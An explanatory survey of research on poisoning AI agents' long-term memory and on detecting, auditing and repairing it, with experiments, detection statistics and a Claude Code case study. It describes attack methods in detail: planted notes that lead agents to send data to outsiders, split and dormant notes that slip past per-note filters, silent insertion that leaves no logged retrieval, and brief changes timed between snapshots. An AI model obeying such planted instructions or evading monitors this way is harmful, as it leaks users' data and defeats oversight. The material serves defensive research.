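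The benchmark mainly measures what happens once an agent has a reason to remember harmful content. Chen and colleagues assume the content has already reached the agent, and in 44% of cases it arrives in a user's message. In the one case they print in detail, the user's task tells the agent to save the dangerous exception in long-term memory. The 84.2% is therefore not the chance that a stranger's PDF will enter an agent's memory.

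The share of cases that ended in harm also varied widely across configurations, from 34% to 65%, and no memory system was safest with every framework and model. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration. On a sample of 500 records, the judge model's verdicts matched one person's 90.6% of the time and another's 91.8%.

### Retrieved notes that the agent ignores

The largest drop in the table comes between retrieving the rule and acting on it. Jun Wen Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* shows the same drop. Leong planted a false record of past work that showed the agent copying an outside address on an email. In every type of task, the memory search delivered this record to GPT-4.1, usually as the first result. The agent then sent or drafted an email to the outside address in 60 of 60 meeting follow-ups, but in only 2 of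 60 project updates and none of 60 compliance reports.

An attack tested on only one type of task could therefore look unstoppable or harmless, depending on the task. The result also complicates detection. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved a poisoned rule in all 20 of their runs but never sent anything to the attacker. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a model retrieved the rule would have flagged all of these runs. The alarms would still be of some use, because the rule was still in memory and another model might obey it, but they would not show that a theft had been completed.

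### The sign that a logged retrieval leaves

Leong mainly asked whether a monitor can detect memory poisoning from the log of an agent's tool calls. In the basic attack, a document leads the agent to store a rule containing an outside address. In a later session, the agent emails an outsider or shares something with them.

If the agent can get the address only by calling a logged memory tool, a successful attack has to include that call before the agent sends anything. Leong tested this in eight experiments with four models, two memory search methods, and two ways of getting data out (email and document sharing). The retrieval came first in all 289 successful attacks. Leong describes the result as close to a matter of logic, since an agent cannot use an address it does not have. The result would not hold if the agent could guess the address or find it elsewhere.

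Many frameworks don't wait for the agent to ask. They search the memory themselves and insert the matching notes into the prompt before the model starts. The agent makes no tool call, so a log of tool calls contains no retrieval. Leong compared the two designs using GPT-4.1 and the false record of past work:

| How the record reached the agent | Successful attacks | Attacks in which a logged call returned the record |
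|---|---:|---:|
| Through a memory tool | 80 | 80 |
| Inserted by the framework | 141 | 0 |

Silently inserting memory into the prompt does not appear to protect the agent. Hermes, one of the frameworks Chen and colleagues tested, automatically adds its built-in memory to the prompt at the start of each session. Attacks on its three configurations succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the other 21 configurations.

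The zero in the table is the number of visible retrievals, not alarms. A classifier that Leong trained on other sessions still flagged some of these attacks based on other features, such as the agent drafting an email and then sending it. In a separate comparison, the classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a logged memory tool and none of 57 that used silent insertion.

An earlier version of Leong's paper suggested that agents skip the memory lookup when the rule is already in the prompt. Leong tested this by putting the rule in the prompt every time but in the memory only half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule in 108 of 108 runs when the memory contained it and in none of 108 when it did not, and GPT-4.1 gave the same result. The earlier tests had shown no retrieval of the rule because the memory tool had no rule to return. Every prompt in the experiment told the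 agent to consult its memory, so the results do not establish what agents do without that instruction.

### Many runs of a few scenarios

The counts of 289 and 141 make the evidence look stronger than it is. Leong ran each scenario many times, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to give the same result, so they add little independent evidence. If *n* independent scenarios produce no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as this, at 95% confidence:

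> upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

The limit would be 2.7% if the 141 attacks were independent, but they came from only nine distinct scenarios, which raises it to 30%. Leong had planned 36 scenarios for this comparison but discovered afterwards that one of the varied factors changed nothing, which left only 12. Silent insertion succeeded in nine of them, one short of the ten Leong had required in advance, and Leong treats the comparison as suggestive. The prompts also differed slightly. All the agents had a memory tool, but only those that needed it to get the record received a hint to use it.

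The 289 attacks came from 87 distinct scenarios. No single experiment had enough scenarios to establish an exception rate below 10%, and the upper limits ranged from 10% to 35%. Much of the support comes from the logical argument, which explains why there should be no exceptions as long as the memory tool is the only source of the address.

### Why the sign makes a poor alarm

Honest agents show this sign too, which is why Leong's detector raised so many false alarms. Across 13 models and 4,160 harmless sessions, the sign appeared in 57.6% of sessions when the instructions required the agent to consult its memory, and still in 24.7% when this was optional. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and the detector catches 98% of them, as Leong's did. At the lower of the two false positive rates:

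> true alarms: 100 × 0.98 = 98
>
> false alarms: 9,900 × 0.247 ≈ 2,445
>
> share of alarms that are real: 98 ÷ (98 + 2,445) ≈ 3.85%

At the higher rate, only 1.7% of alarms would be real. The attack in this design requires retrieval before sending, but so does much of the work that people want an agent with a memory to do.

Leong had recommended using the sign as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the company. The recipient check had looked perfect because every harmless email in the original test went to a colleague. Leong then gave agents honest reasons to write to clients, vendors and auditors. The recipient check flagged all 129 of these emails, and the two checks together still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. Leong withdrew the recommendation. The invoice assistant would have the same problem, because almost everyone it pays is outside the company.

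Writes to memory leave a similar sign. Leong examined 28 successful attacks in which the agent received the rule silently and retrieved nothing. In 24 of them, the agent saved something to memory before sending. When Leong repeated the experiment and recorded what the agents saved, all 37 saves that preceded a successful attack contained the attacker's content. But the agent also saved something before sending in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When neither the write nor the retrieval used a tool, neither sign appeared in any of 53 successful attacks.

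A company can record silent insertions by logging the framework's own lookups. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring data, defines separate records for retrieval and memory operations. With these records, the invoice company could find out that the false note entered the prompt before the payment. It would still need the note's content and the payment details to connect the two, because the order of operations alone doesn't show which note the assistant used. It would also need separate evidence, such as the supplier's confirmation, to establish that the note was false.

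### Notes that become harmful later

A company could instead try to stop bad notes before they enter memory. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. With clean memory, the models gave the intended answer 91% to 97% of the time. With poisoned memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer 55% to 67% of the time.

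The cases differ in when the harm becomes visible. Some put the whole attack in one record, such as a note that replaces a supplier's account number. Others spread it over several records, which might say that the supplier has two accounts, that the second is faster, and what its number is. In a third group, one record, such as a rule about who receives a copy of the month-end report, stays inactive until a certain situation arises. Checks run when a record was saved to memory stopped many attacks that used a single, openly harmful record, but were much less reliable against split and dormant attacks.

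Gao and colleagues explain the difference by removing records from the agent's prompt and measuring how much the answer changes. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the change when record *i* is missing, and Δ*ᵢⱼ* the change when *i* and *j* are both missing. The interaction between the two records is:

> interaction = Δ*ᵢ* + Δ*ⱼ* − Δ*ᵢⱼ*

Suppose removing one or both notes scores 1 if the attack stops working and 0 if the answer stays the same. The interaction between two notes is the sum of the scores for removing each one alone, minus the score for removing both. If the attack needs both notes, any of these removals stops it, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it needs only the first, the interaction is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For a dormant note, Gao and colleagues compare its influence in the triggering situation with its influence in an ordinary one.

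A filter that examines each note on arrival can't measure either quantity, because the other notes or the triggering situation may not exist yet. The detectors that Hu and Wang tested on split attacks, which examined one tool response at a time, had the same difficulty. A stricter filter could reject any note that mentions an account number or an outside address, but the invoice assistant needs legitimate notes of that sort. A check at retrieval has a better chance, because the notes are then together in the prompt and the task is known.

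### Blaming the model for a poisoned document

If a monitor misses the poisoning but somebody notices the harm, the company still has to find the cause. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that shared a document store and worked together on reports for executives. The researchers uploaded documents that looked like compliance policies and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports where the rules forbade them.

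In tests on five fairly small models, a single document raised the share of outputs containing a forbidden identifier by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points. These averages leave out five of the 70 documents, which had no measurable effect on the main model. In a longer test with some of the most effective documents, the damage reached its full extent within five sessions and continued through the twentieth, though the attacker did nothing further.

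Four classifiers checked the documents on upload and retrieval, as well as the finished reports. In the paper's detailed results, two of the four detected nothing, including AprielGuard, which its developers trained specifically to recognise memory poisoning. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents on upload. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that none of the four detected anything. All four had caught older memory attacks whose text contained more obvious commands or triggers.

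Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases of confirmed harm and applied three published methods that use an agent's logs to find the cause of its failure. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, although a planted document had caused every one. A company that relied on this method might retrain its model but leave the document in place, and the forbidden identifiers would appear again in the next report.

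The paper also proves that no examination of the model's behaviour can rule out this mistake, because a badly behaved model with clean memory could produce any series of session logs that poisoned memory produces. The argument has the same form as Pandey and colleagues' proof about the two scheduling assistants, and it also depends on information missing from the monitor's view, since these logs do not record where a retrieved document came from. Even a defence designed to track this can lose the information in storage. FIDES labels untrusted data during a session, but in 101 of 110 tests the label was lost when a document passed through the store into a later session, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

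In practice, the logs may be more useful than the proof suggests. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier. A misbehaving model could invent such a citation, so the proof still holds. But an investigator who had the reasoning could look up the document, ask who uploaded it, and rerun the task without it.

### A poisoned memory in Claude Code

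Memory poisoning already happens outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite an investigation by Microsoft's Defender team, which in 60 days found 31 companies in 14 industries planting content in the memories of AI assistants. Cisco's researchers staged a more serious compromise against Claude Code and reported it to Anthropic.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user approved. During the installation, a script in the project rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer, along with settings that affected every later prompt. The script also changed the user's configuration so that the memory feature would turn back on if the user turned it off.

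The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, so the model treated text planted in those lines as rules from its user. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and the agent obeyed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the source code and gave no warning. The planted text remained active in other projects, in later sessions and after a restart.

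A log of the agent's tool calls could show little more than one installation command, which the user had approved. It would not include the memory write, because the installation script changed the files without using a memory tool, or the retrieval, because the framework later loaded them without a retrieval call. Sensors in the operating system could record the file changes, and an installer that rewrites the agent's memory for unrelated projects is unusual enough to justify an alarm. The bad advice would appear in the log as part of a routine question and answer.

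In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers calls the path to compromise "surprisingly ordinary", because the agent's offer to install the packages was simply helpful behavior. Help Net Security's interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (April 2026), describes how a single poisoned memory can also reach other users and the helper agents that an agent starts.

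Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so a planted note no longer has the same authority over the model. According to Cisco, Anthropic also considers the user of the machine fully trusted. Under that policy, scripts that run under the user's account may change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A monitor that checks only permissions would accept such changes, so detecting them would require watching the files for unexpected writes or comparing them with trusted copies.

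## Checking the system's state against a trusted baseline

A monitor that follows events can miss an attacker changing the assistant's settings or memory. But the change often stays in place, and the company can find it later by comparing the system's present state with a trusted copy. This is called *state monitoring*, and it can reveal tampering that no sensor logged. It works only if the trusted copy is good and the company can tell an attacker's changes from its own.

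### Record, compare, restore

The company first records a *trusted baseline* of the weights, settings, permissions and memory. For a large file, it can store a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct another file with the same hash.

Later the company calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, somebody has to find out whether the change was authorised, for example by looking for an approved change request. If it wasn't, the company restores the trusted copy.

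How much a difference means depends on how often that part of the state normally changes. For the invoice assistant:

| Part of the state | Normal changes | What an unexpected difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only when the company installs a new version | A fault or tampering |
| Settings and permissions | A few times a month, by an administrator | Tampering, or an administrator who skipped the paperwork |
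| Supplier notes | Dozens of times a day, by the assistant | Very little |

### What a matching hash proves

An attacker who can replace a model file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. Developers can prevent this by signing the hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a widely used signing system. The signer logs in to prove their identity and signs the file, and a public log records the identity and signature for others to check.

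A valid signature and a matching hash prove that the file has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was safe at the time. The firm that planted a backdoor in the bank's loan model could have signed the model with the backdoor already in it.

The check also covers only signed files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and metadata distributed with a model. Developers often sign the weights but not these smaller files, because users expect to edit them. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs blocks the attack.

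Signing a file protects it only if someone checks the signature. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to set up the checks themselves. KServe, a common platform for running models, usually downloads the weights from an address whose contents can change, after the other security checks have finished. Kliukovkin proposes hashing the weights as they download, which adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for hashing them in a separate pass afterwards.

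This check would happen only once. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the weights afterwards, and if the model server then restarted on its own, it would load the altered weights without a new check.

Weights can also change after the server has loaded them. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates this with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. Flipping one bit of an image-recognition model in a graphics processor's memory cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Users would quickly notice such a large drop, but checking the file on disk would not reveal the cause, because the file would still match its hash.

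Error-correcting memory makes these attacks harder. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that error correction greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the errors from a 2026 attack called GPUThor. On one card with error correction on, the attack forced a restart about every two hours, and an ordinary monitor could record those restarts.

### Signed weights and the copies people run

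Many people run a *quantized* copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but a dishonest one could sign a tampered copy just as easily. To confirm that a copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

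*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. The file format has no field for the software environment, and differences in how computers round numbers can change the result.

Liu and Tsai could often recover the missing information. In four repositories that disclosed more than most, they could not reproduce any of the main files from the published details alone. They then added the missing compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. One choice of compiler setting gave the same output on every machine they tested and hardly affected the model's quality.

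A checker could accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match, but an attacker could then keep malicious changes within the tolerance. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a more targeted edit evaded the statistical check altogether. Even an exact match won't reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because an untampered conversion will reproduce it.

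### Attesting what a machine has loaded

A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot hash the files on the provider's servers, but *hardware attestation* can provide evidence instead. The processor measures the software that loads when the machine starts and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer then compares the measurement with the value they expect.

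On AI servers, the main processor and the graphics processor each supply a signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after both pass the check. The hardware also encrypts the weights and prompts while the model runs, which keeps the machine's operator from reading or altering them.

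A measurement of the software may not cover the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes an open-source server that hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The customer can trust this hash because the attestation identifies the server program, and anyone can read that program's code. An auditor who has tested the same weights can certify the results, such as a score for resisting prompt injection. The customer can then confirm that the provider is running the model the auditor tested, without receiving the weights.

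*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that customers can neither turn on the protected mode nor check its evidence unless the provider lets them. Attackers may also be able to extract information through side channels, such as timing. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since the protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper processors slows most language-model queries by less than 7%.

### Changes that come and go between snapshots

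Suppose an attacker raises the assistant's payment limit, gets a large fraudulent invoice paid, and restores the old limit ten minutes after the first change. The company compares its settings with the baseline every hour. If the attack starts at a random time, the chance that a snapshot falls within it is:

> probability of detection = *d* ÷ *T*, when *d* is less than *T*

Here *d* is how long the change lasts and *T* is the time between snapshots. With hourly snapshots, a ten-minute change has a one-in-six chance of being caught. If the attacker makes four attempts at independent random times, the chance of at least one detection rises to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%.

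A permanent change will still be there at the next snapshot, but the company finds it an average of half an hour after it was made, and by then the money may be gone.

An attacker who knows the snapshot schedule can avoid detection much more often than the formula suggests. If the company takes snapshots exactly on the hour, it will never catch a change that starts at 9:05 and ends at 9:15. Taking snapshots at random times prevents the attacker from planning around them. If they average one an hour, the chance of catching the change is 1 − *e*^(−*d*/*T*), or about 15%, which is slightly less than one in six.

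Researchers faced this problem earlier with small unattended devices. *ERASMUS* (2017) has each device measure its own state on a schedule and store the results for later collection. The design protects the clock so that malware can't influence the timing. It doesn't need to protect the stored results, because a missing or altered result is a sign of tampering.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a surprise check can fail, because malware that notices the request can erase itself before the measurement. The paper presents hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed and stores that time where malware cannot alter it. Each check covers this time as well as the memory's contents. If an attacker changes the program and then restores it, the new modification time reveals the change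 even though the contents match.

The company could similarly keep every version of its settings on a separate system. This would add an event record to the state check, which would no longer depend on *d*. It would help less with the supplier notes, because the assistant edits them all day and a recent modification time is normal.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

An earlier copy of a system's settings can be a poor baseline for checking permissions. If an invoice assistant already had an unnecessary right to edit the supplier register last month, comparing its current settings with last month's won't reveal the problem.

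The company can instead compare the permissions it has granted with the ones the assistant has used. It can then identify permissions that have gone unused for a year and consider removing them before an attacker finds them.

Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions across several cloud platforms. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. *SkillScope* (2026) found that excessive privileges were widespread in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The excess came mainly from the written instructions, so a review that checked only the code or the permission settings could miss much of it.

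The privileges the assistant uses are only a rough guide to the ones it needs. It may need some only at the end of the financial year. It may also use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in which six did this in more than 30% of cases. A log of their actions would make the extra privileges look necessary.

### Attacks that use the agent's right to edit itself

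Comparing an agent's state with a trusted baseline works worst for state the agent is supposed to change. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that run on a user's own computer. It calls an agent's stored memory, instructions and configuration its *self-state*, because they shape how the agent behaves later. The agent needs permission to edit some of this state to do its job, and an attacker who has taken control of the agent, for example through a prompt injection, can use the same permission.

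Let *π*(*x*) stand for everything a detector receives about an operation *x*, such as which account made the change, which file it changed, and by how many bytes. An attack *a* overlaps with a legitimate update *ℓ* if:

> *π*(*a*) = *π*(*ℓ*)

As with the genuine and forged letters about a new bank account, a detector that relies only on this input has to classify both the same way. A detector that also read the new text, or had information about the agent's current task, might tell the two apart. Chen, Denis and colleagues do not claim that every attack overlaps with a legitimate update.

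They built a simple agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and recorded its activity on Linux with five tools. For each of three targets (memory, instructions and configuration), their catalogue of attacks included modifying content, adding it, deleting it and making it unreadable. The changes ranged from replacing a whole file to altering four bytes or fewer.

In 35 of the test's 55 attack runs, malicious text in a message, file or tool response led the agent to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made changes such as deletions directly from the agent's account. Those 20 runs test whether a defence notices the change, but they don't show that a model could be tricked into making it.

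For comparison, the agent changed its own state in 32 of 60 natural runs with no attack. These runs covered 20 tasks in coding, research, computer operations and general assistance.

| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attack runs flagged | Natural runs flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIDE | A watched file differs from its snapshot | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | An event matches a rule about changes to these files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
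| STIDE | A program makes an unfamiliar series of requests to the operating system (system calls) | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | The pattern of links between programs and files looks abnormal | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical baseline for each type of work | A write has an unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Small decision tree | A write resembles the attacks in its training data | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

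AIDE, the file-integrity checker, flagged every natural run in which the agent changed its own state and none of the other 28. It detects changes reliably but can't identify who initiated them. STIDE caught every attack, but it also flagged 26 of the 28 natural runs that changed nothing. Its false positive rate was 97%, so it was barely more useful than flagging every run.

The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it works only on attacks that write to a file in a way it can measure. That excludes 32 of the 55 attacks, so it caught 27% of the full set. The test was also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42% to 90% for the true positive rate and 0% to 13% for the false positive rate.

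Poor records did not cause these mistakes. In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, the researchers could always identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent. When the malicious text came from a file, they could usually trace the path from reading that file to writing the new state. But they could trace the same path in the clean runs, because agents often read a document and then save something from it, so the records did not show whether the agent should have made the change.

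The four types of work are not a representative sample of how people use agents, and all the tests used one simplified agent, so error rates would probably differ on another system. The overlap should remain wherever an agent edits its own state and the detector has no information about why.

### Locked files and protected backups

A company could avoid the detection problem by preventing the agent from changing the files. Chen, Denis and colleagues tested five ways of locking a memory file against six operations. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from editing its contents, but the agent could still delete or replace it because it controlled the folder. Three stronger locks blocked all six operations. They also blocked an update the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and changed the same file. Such a lock suits the payment limits, which the assistant never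 needs to edit, but it would stop the assistant from keeping supplier notes. A separate route for approved updates could avoid this trade-off.

Backups can reverse the changes an attack made, though they don't prevent the attack. They survive only if the agent can't reach them. An attack that also destroyed backups left nothing to restore when the backups were under the agent's own account. Backups under a different account restored the original files exactly, including after all eight attacks in a further test.

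Restoring an old copy also discards every legitimate update made since. In the 236 clean runs that Chen, Denis and colleagues examined, the typical run changed one part of the agent's state. The average number of parts changed per run ranged from 0.15 in coding to 2.09 in computer operations, so how much a restore discards depends heavily on the agent's work.

Somebody also has to choose a copy from before the attack. The false supplier note in the earlier example was in memory for six weeks before it affected a payment. If the invoice company keeps 30 days of backups, they all contain the note. Restoring an older copy would remove it but also lose six weeks of genuine notes. In the experiments, the researchers already knew which copy was clean.

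### Checks when state is summarised, merged or restored

The software around the model can change an agent's state without the agent choosing to. When a conversation becomes too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary. It may also merge several stored notes into one, or return the agent to an earlier state after a mistake. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes checking the state at each of these points, as well as when the agent reads, acts or passes work to another agent.

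They cite experiments that show what can go wrong:

- **Summaries can drop rules.** Summarising software kept an average of only 17% of the user's restrictions. The invoice assistant could lose the instruction to phone a supplier before paying a new account.
- **Merged notes can gain authority.** In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. A suggestion from a supplier's document could end up looking like company policy.
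- **A rollback can leave something behind.** The server that runs the model keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. In 25 of 63 tests, results from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision, although the text of that attempt was no longer in the prompt.

Comparing files would not reveal the last problem, because the leftover data is in the server's working memory. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording which server session belongs to each saved copy. After a rollback, the software can check whether the current session matches the restored copy. If the provider doesn't share session information, the company can send the whole prompt again without the stored results.

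At each point, the software records hashes and labels for the input and output, along with the source of the content and any approvals. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so later tampering breaks the chain. Fixed rules can do most of the checks, such as whether an invoice number still appears in a summary. If a summary rewords an instruction, a language model has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

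Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 staged runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained a planted fault, such as a dropped restriction or an approval that the agent used twice.

| Records available to the checks | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Standard records of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| State-transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0.0% |
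| State-transfer records, with a model for some checks | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The fixed rules missed a restriction only when rewording had removed it. Most checks took less than 25 microseconds, and checking a summary took about 80.

These rates probably overstate how well the design would work in practice, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to expose. The design raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. The comparison with the tool-call log is more informative, since both were tested on the same runs. The log missed most of the faults because they happened between tool calls.

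### Removing a bad memory and keeping the good ones

A company that finds a poisoned note would rather delete that note than restore the whole memory. *MemSecBench*, which followed malicious rules from a document to a harmful action, also tested this *selective repair*. The agent received a general request to clean up its memory, without being told which rule was bad. A repair counted as successful only if the rule was gone and every required legitimate memory remained.

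| Result in cases where the poisoning had succeeded | Share |
|---|---:|
| The agent removed the malicious rule | 86.3% |
| The agent kept all the required legitimate memories | 62.5% |
| The agent did both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the rule but damaged something else. If the invoice assistant did this, it might stop paying the attacker but forget which suppliers had agreed to a discount. A test that checked only whether the bad rule was gone would have made repair look much safer than it was.

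Success rates ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 configurations. Both extremes came from the same memory system, A-MEM, combined with different models and agent software, so a company would need to test the exact combination it uses.

Much of the difficulty in repairing a poisoned store is finding the bad entry. When Gao and colleagues deleted the poisoned entry and repeated the task, the model returned to the clean answer in more than 90% of the cases where it had previously given the attacker's answer.

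Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 malicious entries. The score combined three measures, each from 0 to 1:

> recovery score = harmonic mean(malicious entries removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison returning

The harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low. Doing nothing scores 0 because it removes no malicious entries, and wiping the whole store also scores 0 because it keeps no useful memory.

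The best method, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. Detectors that examined the text of each entry scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. They checked for signs of injection and leaked secrets, but the malicious entries were mostly plausible false statements. Such a detector would not flag a note with a supplier's new account number, but a record that the note came from an emailed PDF would give the company a reason to remove it.

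These scores come from a small benchmark that Munirathinam also created, so they are better evidence of the large gap between the methods than of how often either would work elsewhere. Deleting by source also requires an accurate record of the source. If the assistant has merged the PDF's instruction into a note that it labels as its own, the deletion will miss the instruction.

Wiping the store was the only automatic method that removed malicious instructions embedded in otherwise genuine notes from trusted sources. Deleting such a note would also delete the true information in it. The *memorywire* recovery tool sets aside the suspicious notes it finds so a person can decide which parts to keep.

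## Audits: how often, how much, and what they find

An audit is an examination somebody makes at intervals or after something has gone wrong. It goes deeper than an automatic comparison with a trusted copy because an auditor can judge whether a new supplier note is true, as well as notice that it is new. The invoice company could audit its logs for attacks that raised no alarm at the time. It could also audit stored data, such as the notes, and check the model itself for a backdoor or other planted behaviour.

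### How long a compromise lasts

The *dwell time* of a compromise is the time between its start and its discovery. Suppose the company holds an audit at regular intervals of length *T*, and each audit has a probability *q* of finding a compromise that is there to find. A compromise that starts at a random moment waits *T*/2 on average for the first audit. It takes 1/*q* audits on average to find it, so another 1/*q* − 1 intervals pass after the first audit:

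> expected dwell time = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1)

| Audit interval | Probability of finding the compromise each time | Expected dwell time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One month | 100% | 0.5 months |
| One month | 80% | 0.75 months |
| One month | 50% | 1.5 months |
| One month | 10% | 9.5 months |
| Half a month | 50% | 0.75 months |

If monthly audits find the problem half the time, raising that figure to 80% shortens the average delay before detection as much as auditing twice as often. Some delays are much longer than the average. With *q* at 50%, one compromise in 64 is still undetected after six audits. The false supplier note in the earlier example led to a payment after six weeks, and monthly audits with the same *q* would have about a 60% chance of finding it before then.

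The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding an attack. That assumption fails if the auditor works through the same checklist every month and the checklist covers only half of the possible attacks. The first audit has a 50% chance of success, but no later audit will find what the first one missed. Changing the auditor or the method between audits reduces this problem. As with snapshots, some audits should come at unpredictable times.

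### How many entries to read

Auditors rarely have time to read everything. If they check a random share *f* of a large store that contains *k* corrupted entries, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is approximately:

> probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

For a memory of 10,000 entries:

| Corrupted entries | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Share to check for a 95% chance |
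|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

Sampling works well against widespread corruption but is likely to miss a single false entry, which may be all the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues poisoned a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, in training text equivalent to about 155 million documents of that length. An auditor would have to read about 1.8 million of them, or 1.2%, for a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 250.

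The auditor also has to recognise a corrupted entry when reading it. If the auditor does so only half the time, the 40% in the table falls to 22%. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as the supplier's signed contract, to recognise a false account number.

The sampling result also gives *q* in the dwell-time formula. If the company reads 500 entries a month and ten are corrupted, *q* is 40% and the expected dwell time is two months. Reading 125 entries a week instead gives almost the same dwell time. The expected dwell time therefore depends mainly on how many entries the auditors read per month, as long as each sample is random and independent of the others.

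An attacker can defeat a sample that isn't random. If the auditors always read the newest entries, they will miss a planted note once it is old enough. But the company can benefit from choosing entries deliberately if it reads the riskiest ones first. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 notes contain an account number. Checking all 400 against contracts takes fewer readings than a 5% sample and would expose every false account number. It would miss a note telling the assistant to skip a check, so the company should still sample the rest.

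### What a tamper-evident log proves

An audit of logs is worth little if the attacker can edit them first. In a *tamper-evident* log, such as the one Shah and Kathrotia propose, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry. An attacker who controls the machine could still change an old entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To make such changes detectable, the company regularly sends the latest hash to somebody outside the attacker's reach, such as the auditor. The auditor can later recalculate the chain up to that point and compare the results. The attacker can still change, undetected, any entries written since the company last sent a hash.

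A chain that passes this check proves that nobody has altered or removed the entries it covers, but not that the software recorded everything or that the entries were true when written. A hash chain over the Copilot Studio log that Datadog tested would have passed every check, despite the missing entries.

An auditor needs a second record of the same activity to find events that were never logged. The invoice company could check its bank statement for payments that are missing from its payment log.

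### Monitoring and auditing a malicious controller

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) compares continuous monitoring with random audits on SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact each other. A central service called the Provider registers users and agents and issues a one-time key when an agent's owner permits a contact. An attacker who takes over the Provider could admit users without checking their identity, ignore an order to shut down an agent, or let a forbidden agent through. The researchers carried out 16 such attacks.

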